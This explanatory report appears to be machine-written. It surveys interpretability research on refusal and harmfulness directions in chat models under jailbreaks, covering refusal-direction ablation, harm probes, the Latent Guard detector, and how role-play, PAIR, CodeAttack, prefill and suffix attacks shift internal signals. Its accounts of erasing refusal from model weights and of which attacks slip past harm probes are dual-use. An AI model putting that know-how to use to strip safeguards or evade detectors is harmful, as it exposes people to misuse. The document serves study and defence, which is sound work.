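# Refusal and harmfulness signals inside a language model in the turns after a jailbreak

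## What do researchers measure when they look for refusal and harmfulness inside a model?

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, like those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. Researchers have found patterns in these activations that track how harmful a request is and whether the model is about to refuse it. They can measure these patterns during a jailbreak and in the messages that follow.

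Suppose a user jailbreaks a model into writing a convincing phishing email, then directly asks how to forge a prescription in the next turn (a turn is one user message together with the model's reply). The transcript doesn't show whether the model represented the harm while it wrote the email, meaning that its activations resembled those that harmful requests usually produce. It could have written the same email either way. The transcript also doesn't show whether the refusal signal is back at full strength when the user asks about prescriptions, or whether the first turn still weakens it. A refusal would be weak evidence that the signal had recovered, since the model may have come close to answering.

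### Where in the conversation the readings come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives a whole conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template, which differs from model to model, joins the messages and inserts control tokens that mark where a user's message ends and where the reply should begin. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, points out that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

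Nearly all current chat models are transformers. For every token a transformer holds a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and updates it at each of its layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, the layer makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

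The attention step (Attn) brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The second step, a small neural network (MLP), uses only that token's vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because neither step uses later tokens, later text never changes an earlier token's vector. A measurement at the first request therefore stays the same as the conversation continues, while a measurement at the second request uses the vectors of later tokens.

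The two most important places to measure a model's activations are the instruction-end position, which is the last token of the user's message, and the turn-end position, which is the control token or short run of control tokens that closes the message before the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the instruction-end position, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the turn-end position, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so accepted harmful requests were grouped with accepted harmless ones. The researchers also extracted a harmfulness direction from the instruction-end position that was distinct from the refusal direction.

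Activations at the turn end also use unusually few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated between 8.6 and 14.7 effective dimensions there in four open models. The figure was above 33 at ordinary content tokens in the three models with a published comparison. With so few dimensions, almost any two directions overlap by chance, so a test for moral content has no power at the turn end. It is therefore better to measure a request's harmfulness at the instruction end and use the turn end only to measure the model's decision about whether to refuse.

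### Directions and projections

A direction, in this field, is a vector in activation space along which some concept varies. The usual way to find one is to take the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests, $D_{\text{harmful}}$, and a set of harmless ones, $D_{\text{harmless}}$, records the activation of each at a fixed layer and position, averages the two sets separately and subtracts:

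$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Dividing $r$ by its own length $\lVert r \rVert$ gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$. The projection of any new activation $x$ is then the single number

$$p(x) = \hat{r}^{\top} x,$$

which measures how far $x$ extends along the direction and ignores everything else about it.

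Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful requests, A and B, produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones, C and D, produce (1, 1) and (3, −1). The harmful mean is (5, 4) and the harmless mean is (2, 0), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Request | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
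| Harmful A, asked plainly | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful B, asked plainly | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Harmless C | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless D | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| Harmful A, inside a jailbreak | (8, −2) | 3.2 |

The jailbreak has halved the projection of request A. In the rest of this report, suppression means a drop in a request's projection below its value when a user asks the same request plainly in a fresh conversation. The comparison has to use the same request because a low projection may only reflect a milder request. In the two-turn example, suppose the question about prescriptions has a projection of 6.0 in a fresh conversation. A projection near 6.0 after the phishing email would be a reset, while 3.5 would be carry-over, an effect of the earlier turn on how the model represents the later request.

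Many papers instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of $x$. In the table, harmless request C has a far lower projection than harmful request A, but both have a cosine of about 0.99 or more because their vectors point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in length. Projections reported in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with cosines reported in another.

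### The refusal direction

The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for each. They computed the difference in means between the harmful and harmless instructions at each layer, for each control token after the instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

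They tested each candidate direction on 32 more instructions of each kind. They selected the one whose removal lowered refusal most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and removing it barely changed the model's output on them. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only block the first word of "I cannot", which would stop refusals without affecting whatever produces them. The selected direction came from layer 12 in Llama-3 8B, at the token that closes the user's message, and from the last token before the reply in the Qwen models.

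With the direction in hand they made two interventions. Ablation subtracts the projection from every activation, at all layers and all tokens:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

In the toy model, this turns request A from (4, 5) into (0.16, −0.12), whose projection is zero. Addition puts the whole vector $r$ into the activations at a single layer. This would move harmless request C from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the original position of harmful request A.

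Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablation made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers, while addition made them refuse harmless instructions as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues then built the ablation into the weights of several models. On 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the share that Qwen 7B answered rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B answered 79.9%, but only 22.6% when its default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe, was placed before the conversation. Text in the context can evidently restore a good deal of refusal in some models even when the direction is missing, though the same prompt made little difference to Qwen.

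These results are causal because the request stays the same and only the one component changes. Removing it shows that refusal depends on it, and adding it shows that it is enough to cause refusal. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results, since scores on common benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, apart from a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, a test full of conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The direction's meaning is much less certain. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so comparing the two cannot distinguish "this is harmful" from "I will refuse", and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their vector might encode harm or danger.

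They also ran an early test of a jailbreak on Qwen 1.8B, appending one adversarial suffix, a string optimised to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful instructions. The cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random suffix of equal length left it high. The random suffix is a good control, but the test covers only one suffix on one small model.

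Later work uses the same interventions but no longer assumes that there is only one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent and found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They also showed that ablating one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from crime to requests that lack information. Typical cosines between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way. The effects of ablation varied more. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction for one category undid between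 14% and 39% of refusals across the whole test set, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 undid 69.5%.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that this reasoning could lead the model to refuse or keep it from refusing, so a measurement taken before the reasoning starts may not predict whether the model will refuse. Researchers still commonly measure the single direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, extracts it by difference in means and reads it at the last token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. A low projection on this direction is good evidence that one important part of refusal has weakened, but something else in the model could still produce a refusal.

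### Probes and interventions

Much of the research on harmfulness relies on probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to predict a label such as "harmful". The most common kind, a linear probe, learns a weight vector $w$, computes $w^{\top}x$ and compares the result with a threshold. It therefore also uses a projection, onto a direction learned in training to make the predictions accurate. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

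A high probe score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, and that later layers may never use what the probe decodes. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing it and observing the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, calling it amnesic probing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts their finding that a probe's performance did not track how much a property mattered for the task.

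Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on differ from those that affect the model's answers. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separate features, they ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones.

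The experiment was about truth, not refusal, but the same thing could happen with a harmfulness probe. If the probe still fires while a jailbroken model complies, harmfulness can be read from the activations, but only an intervention on them can show whether the model used that information in producing its response.

### No hidden memory between turns

A transformer has no internal state that could carry a jailbreak's effect from one turn to the next. Its weights do not change during a conversation, and it computes each reply from the token sequence it is given. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request, including any blocks of reasoning, which must be returned unaltered. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a few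 minutes between requests, but they too store it as messages.

To save time, a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a cache that the attention step reads. The cache contains no information beyond the tokens, because keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, which is itself a fixed function of the tokens. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) derives this from the definition of the transformer. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything from scratch. With each model always choosing its most likely next token, the output was the same token for token.

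If the phishing email does weaken the refusal signal at the question about prescriptions, the effect must therefore travel through attention, which carries information from the tokens of the old messages to those of the new one. Only the tokens matter, so the second reading is the same whether the model wrote the phishing email or someone pasted it in. Anthropic notes that developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and with an open model a researcher can edit any part of the history. A researcher can replace the email with a refusal, or delete the reply and keep the request, and repeat the measurement at the second request each time to find out which part of the earlier text the effect depends on.

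## Does a jailbroken model still register that a request is harmful?

With some jailbreaks, the model still registers that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreak prompts that suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A model jailbroken this way would write a phishing email even though its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for plainly harmful requests.

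Here, a model registers a request as harmful if the activation at the instruction-end position lies near those of known harmful requests, and if shifting activations in that direction changes the model's answer when asked whether a request could cause harm. The second condition is needed because activations could separate harmful requests from harmless ones on vocabulary alone. This definition does not require awareness. Zhao and colleagues write of a model's "belief", but they define it by the cluster of activations that a request falls into.

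### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The work started from the observation that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests without the control tokens that the chat template normally adds after the user's message. Since the request itself is unchanged, this suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then collected plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, and sorted them by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted supplied two reference clusters, with means $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}$. The researchers scored other requests by which cluster they lay nearer to at each layer. Using cosine similarity, the score is

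$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

The useful cases are the model's mistakes, because harmfulness and refusal then predict opposite scores.

| Request | Score if the token tracks harmfulness | Score if the token tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Higher | Lower |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Lower | Higher |

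Activations at the last token of the user's message tracked whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the turn tracked whether the model refused. The researchers also tested the other control tokens and the tokens just before the end of the message. The last token of the message was the only position that separated both kinds of mistake, refused harmless requests and accepted harmful ones, by harmfulness in every model.

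Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the turn-end position. A model might accept a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless. The turn-end clusters would then still reflect the model's classification of harmfulness, and they would look exactly the same. Clustering can't rule this out, so the researchers used steering, which means adding directions to the model's activations.

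### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

That is only weak evidence that they have different functions, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can still affect each other. The angle also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28.

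Ordinary steering also fails to separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so the supposed harmfulness direction might be a second refusal direction.

The reply inversion test removes this ambiguity. The researchers placed each request inside a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore a word that usually begins a willing reply, while the correct answer for a harmless one is a word of refusal. A direction that makes the model treat the request as more harmful should push the answer towards "Certainly", whereas one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should push it towards "No".

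Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb:

| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
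| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

The two directions have different effects, even though both cause refusals when a user asks for something in the ordinary way. Adding the harmfulness direction changes "No" to "Certainly", which a refusal direction should not do. Adding the refusal direction changes the correct answer about the bomb to "No", the opposite of what a harmfulness direction should do. If the directions were two noisy measurements of one signal, they would have moved the answers the same way.

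The test is less informative about whether refusal steering leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model still judges the request harmless. But "No" is both the correct answer and the refusing one, so the model would give it whether its judgement was intact or the steering had forced the word. The wrong "No" for the bomb fits forced wording better, but it doesn't show whether the steering also changed the judgement.

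A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would mean declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They suspected that fine-tuning teaches a model to use certain words as refusals, and that the direction brings out whichever of those words fits the context. Without the two fixed answers, they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No". They left open whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept.

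Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used the same test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wanted to know what remains in the harm signal for one category, such as fraud, after removing what it shares with harm in general. For each of 11 categories they built a harm vector $v_c$ from 100 pairs of closely matched requests. One pair asks for a plan to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They built a general harm vector from pairs across all the categories and, with $\hat{v}_g$ as its unit vector, subtracted the shared part:

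$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Each remainder $\tilde{v}_c$ was added to the activations of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the same kind of requests when asked to carry them out. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and led the model to refuse 7.1% of requests. This is good evidence that judgement and refusal can vary separately. The two are still related, since categories that strongly affected one usually strongly affected the other, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model.

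### The harm signal under jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues applied their cluster scores to several types of jailbreak prompt. The refusal scores were negative overall, so the prompts were closer to accepted harmless requests than to refused harmful ones. The harmfulness scores stayed high for some prompts.

This result covers only some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues refer in their abstract to "certain jailbreak methods", although one of the researchers' own slides includes the unqualified claim that models identify "those jailbroken prompts" as harmful. Chua and colleagues have since found attacks that lower the harm signal itself.

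The abstract also changed between versions. In July 2025 Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks work "without reversing" the model's belief about harm, but the conference version has "without suppressing", which is a different claim. If scores above zero mean harmful, a jailbreak that lowered a request's score from 0.4 to 0.1 would suppress the signal without reversing it. A score that stays above zero therefore supports the earlier wording, but testing the later one requires a comparison with the same request asked plainly.

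*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply, cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. The prompts that the model now answered scored 0.975 on a harmfulness probe, compared with 0.966 for harmful prompts asked without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters), and the probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in both.

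These numbers show how far a model's behaviour can diverge from a probe's harm score, but a prefill is an easy test of whether the harm signal persists. The prefilled text comes after the user's message, so a probe that reads only the message must give the same score with or without the attack. Probing inside the reply would be a harder test.

### The harm signal without refusal

Someone with access to a model's weights can also fine-tune it to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this training made the model accept requests it had previously refused, but left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

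Other work also finds the harm signal in models that don't refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used a linear direction to separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including base models, which have had no chat training, and models whose refusal direction had been removed. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that, in the OLMo model family, harmfulness directions from late in pretraining have a modest effect when added to the finished chat model, while directions from after pretraining steer it much more effectively. Pretraining therefore seems to produce much of the harm signal, and later training connects it to refusal.

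Reblitz-Richardson tested the connection between the harm signal and refusal in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment swapped parts of the model's moral representation between the two requests in a pair, starting with a single harm direction and then adding more. As more was swapped, the model's moral judgements followed the swap more closely, but the effect on refusal stayed about the same as with the harm direction alone. Refusal in this model therefore appears to use the harm signal but little of the model's wider moral knowledge. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation, so a jailbreak could change the decision without changing the harm signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal drew on broader moral content.

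### Latent Guard

If a jailbroken model still registers that a request is harmful, developers could use that signal to catch the request and stop the reply even when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on this idea. It records the activation at the end of the user's message and flags the request if the activation is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. Latent Guard doesn't need a second language model such as Llama Guard 3 8B, which is fine-tuned to classify unsafe content.

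The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on successful jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They also included plain harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless requests that the models had refused. Without the harmless requests, a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly. Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across the jailbreak methods. Its advantage was especially large on persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

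Latent Guard classified 75% of these successful jailbreaks as harmful and the other 25% as harmless. By the researchers' own measure, the model did not register that 25% as harmful, although Latent Guard's boundary may have been badly placed for some of those requests.

Later detectors use more of the same information. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks a request's projection through all the layers and feeds features such as its slope and the layer where harmfulness first appears to a tiny classifier. On adversarial jailbreaks with OLMo2-7B, the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, was 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model. That makes the signal useful in practice, but a detector can also work well by picking up the typical wording of harmful requests.

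### Harm or surface cues?

Harmful and harmless test requests usually differ in topic, vocabulary and punctuation, and a direction computed from their difference will include all of that. Testing a probe on requests from a different source helps check for this problem. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) did this with probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on the residual stream averaged 89% accuracy on requests like those in training but only 60% on requests from elsewhere, so much of what they had learned was evidently specific to the training set.

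A reading at the instruction-end position comes from the activation of the message's last token, so it could change simply because a jailbreak ends with a different word or punctuation mark. A plain request and its jailbroken version should therefore end with the same token when they are compared.

Statistical significance alone is weak evidence that a probe detects what it is meant to detect. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a probe for the content of encoded requests. A permutation test, which compares a probe's performance with its performance on shuffled labels, would have supported the claim that the probe worked on 14 encodings. The researchers instead required the probe to beat its score on text that the model could not possibly decode, and claimed that it worked on only two. They also withdrew an attempt to separate harmfulness from refusal inside the model, because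 they had only correlations and no intervention to support it.

Steering gives evidence about what the harmfulness direction represents. If the direction represented only an incidental cue, such as a typical final punctuation mark, adding it should not make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. It is harder to rule out that the direction represents a topic. A vector that represents weapons might make the model treat the cake request as though it were about weapons, and "Certainly" would then be a sensible answer to whether the request could cause harm.

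Park and colleagues reduce this problem by using matched pairs, in which the harmful and harmless requests share a topic and sentence form. Even so, the remainders for several categories had little or no effect on the model's judgement of harm, and the researchers concluded that these remainders mostly encode the category's topic. They also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still varied together in the data used to compute the vectors.

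The evidence is weakest for the jailbreak prompts themselves. Zhao and colleagues ran the inversion test on plain requests, and their result for jailbreaks is based on the clusters. Many jailbreak prompts contain the original harmful request almost word for word, so a topic cue would keep the harmfulness score high even if the model had stopped treating the request as harmful. A more direct test would be to ask the inversion question about a request while the jailbreak is in place, then check whether subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer.

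Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that a model's written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. A steering result from Llama 2 or Qwen2 may therefore not hold for a model that reasons at length before it replies, so reasoning models need separate tests.

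## Which jailbreaks hide the harm, and which only weaken refusal?

Role-play jailbreaks mostly weaken refusal and leave much of the harm signal in place, while jailbreaks that disguise a request, for example as code, can weaken both. A harm probe applied to the user's message may therefore catch a role-play jailbreak but miss one written as code. The evidence comes mostly from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Researchers disagree about several attacks, partly because they measure harm differently.

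### Harm suppression across many jailbreaks

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that activations in Vicuna, an open chat model, still separated harmful from harmless instructions during a jailbreak. They tested two types of jailbreak on that one model. For *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, preprint 2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests.

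The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping most of the words. They then computed a harm vector by subtracting the model's mean activation on the harmless requests from its mean on the harmful ones, at the last token of the instruction. For each jailbreak that worked, they measured the cosine similarity between its activations and this vector, and compared the result with the similarity for plain harmful requests. The main comparison covered four models that jailbreaks often work on: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

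Successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the harm reading in most of these models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. However, jailbreaks that lowered the reading more did not necessarily succeed more often. The "poems" type lowered it more than almost any other but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. The role-play prompt "evil_confidant" succeeded on about 96% of requests in Qwen 14B, although it lowered the reading relatively little there.

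Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop helps cause the jailbreak. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in activations from adding the jailbreak to a plain request. They subtracted this vector from the activations of prompts that had succeeded, most of which used other types. They then removed the harm component from the vector and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that still succeeded, from a baseline of 100%.

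| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

In the two Vicuna models, the vector lost most of its advantage over a random one when the harm component was removed. In MPT 7B it lost almost none, so jailbreaks of that model must work largely through something else. Even without the harm component, the vectors beat random ones in all four models, so different jailbreaks share some other effect.

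The harm vector may be partly a refusal vector. Ball and colleagues checked it by adding it to harmless requests and confirming that the models refused, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction causes refusal. Ball and colleagues also worked mainly in the middle layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B, at least, the two directions are most alike near the middle. A drop measured there could therefore be a drop in either harmfulness or refusal.

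### Role-play, rewriting and code

Chua and colleagues measured the two signals separately at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions are far apart. They computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, reading each at its usual position. They compared successful prompts from three attacks. DAN ("do anything now") gives the model a persona without restrictions. PAIR has a second language model reword the request repeatedly until the target answers. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

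DAN prompts had a high harm projection and a low refusal projection. For PAIR prompts, the harm projection fell below that of harmless prompts, while the refusal projection stayed high. CodeAttack prompts were low on both projections and lay close to the harmless prompts.

The DAN result fits what Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks, but it conflicts with the earlier work on Vicuna 13B, where every effective jailbreak, including the role-play ones, lowered the harm reading. The models and layers differ. If the Vicuna harm vector also partly represented refusal, a jailbreak that weakened only refusal would have lowered the harm reading too.

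PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal stayed high, which should have made the model refuse. Chua and colleagues write in their summary of results that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their PAIR measurements contradict this.

He, Wang and colleagues offer a possible answer in *JailbreakScope*, a study of seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. In each model they picked out two attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step), one that pushes the output towards words such as "sorry" and one that pushes it towards words of agreement. Under the PAIR attack, the refusal head kept more than 90% of its strength on plain harmful requests in four of the five models, and 69% in Vicuna 7B. But the agreement head also became active. In Llama-2 7B it reached 98% of its strength on harmless requests, compared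 with about −2% on plain harmful ones.

The model may therefore comply because the signal to agree outweighs an intact refusal signal. This is only a hypothesis, since He and colleagues calculated how much each attention head contributed to the output but did not switch the heads off to test it.

Measurements of the refusal signal under adversarial suffixes give mixed results. Arditi and colleagues found that one suffix cut the signal in Qwen 1.8B to about the level of harmless requests. In Llama-2 7B, He and colleagues found that the refusal head stayed at full strength under GCG, a standard method for generating these suffixes. Both results could be right, because one head is only part of what produces refusal.

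The two groups' results for PAIR differ, perhaps because they measured different signals. He and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and by the last layers of Llama-2 7B these probes classified PAIR prompts as harmful. Chua and colleagues found the harm projection below zero. But the probes may well have measured refusal, because when He and colleagues translated two of their three probe directions into vocabulary, the top words included "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. If so, both groups found that refusal stays active under PAIR, and only Chua and colleagues measured harm.

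Chua and colleagues' harm reading for PAIR also needs careful interpretation. It was negative in nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, most strongly in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. They suggest that PAIR rewords requests until they resemble educational questions. But in the first few layers, a token's vector mostly reflects the token itself and a little nearby text, so part of the negative reading probably comes from how the reworded prompts end.

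The attacks separated less cleanly in Qwen2.5-7B. DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high projections on the harm and refusal directions, although Chua and colleagues elsewhere describe PAIR's harm projection as negative in this model too. CodeAttack overlapped with harmless prompts in both models, so it is the clearest case of a jailbreak that hides the harm.

### What role-play changes before the reply

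In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put harmful requests into four fictional or professional frames, such as a historical case analysis, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Across four models and two benchmarks, average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without a frame and from 0% to 10.4% with one.

They then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play. Let $r$ be the difference in mean activation when users ask the requests plainly, and $\delta$ the same difference inside the role-play. The score is

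$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

so 1 means that the difference along $r$ is as large as before, and 0 means that none of it remains. If the plain difference has length 10 and the role-play difference extends 8 along it, the score is 0.8. They calculated it over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens just before the reply. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were:

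| Where and when | AdvBench requests | HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| At the request, when role-play ended refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Just before the reply, when role-play ended refusal | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Just before the reply, when the model still refused | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

Most of the difference remained when measured at the request, but not when measured just before the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. It supports the view that role-play weakens refusal without removing the harmfulness signal. But the score just before the reply was low even when the model still refused, so most of the weakening happened whether or not the jailbreak worked.

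The score at the request also persisted partly because some of the role-play instructions come after the request. Only the persona and the opening of the scenario could have affected the score there.

The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, and removing it could have contributed to the change. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and its AdvBench scores were similar: 0.80 at the request and 0.11 just before the reply.

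To find out which part of the role-play mattered, the researchers tried every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. Harmful compliance, averaged across three of the models, was 13.9% with none of these elements, 17.7% with only the persona, 19.3% with only the scenario and 26.4% with only the instructions. Combining elements had a much larger effect, with the scenario and instructions together raising compliance to 65.8% and all three raising it to 80.2%.

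Interventions confirmed that the activations just before the reply affect refusal. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and strength. The researchers chose and tested those settings on the same requests, so the figure is probably too high. In a later test on separate requests, they replaced the output of three attention heads in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with the heads' output when the scenario is absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points, an effect not seen with random groups of heads. The reverse replacement raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so intervening on these heads was much more effective at undoing the jailbreak than at producing it.

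### One jailbreak at a time

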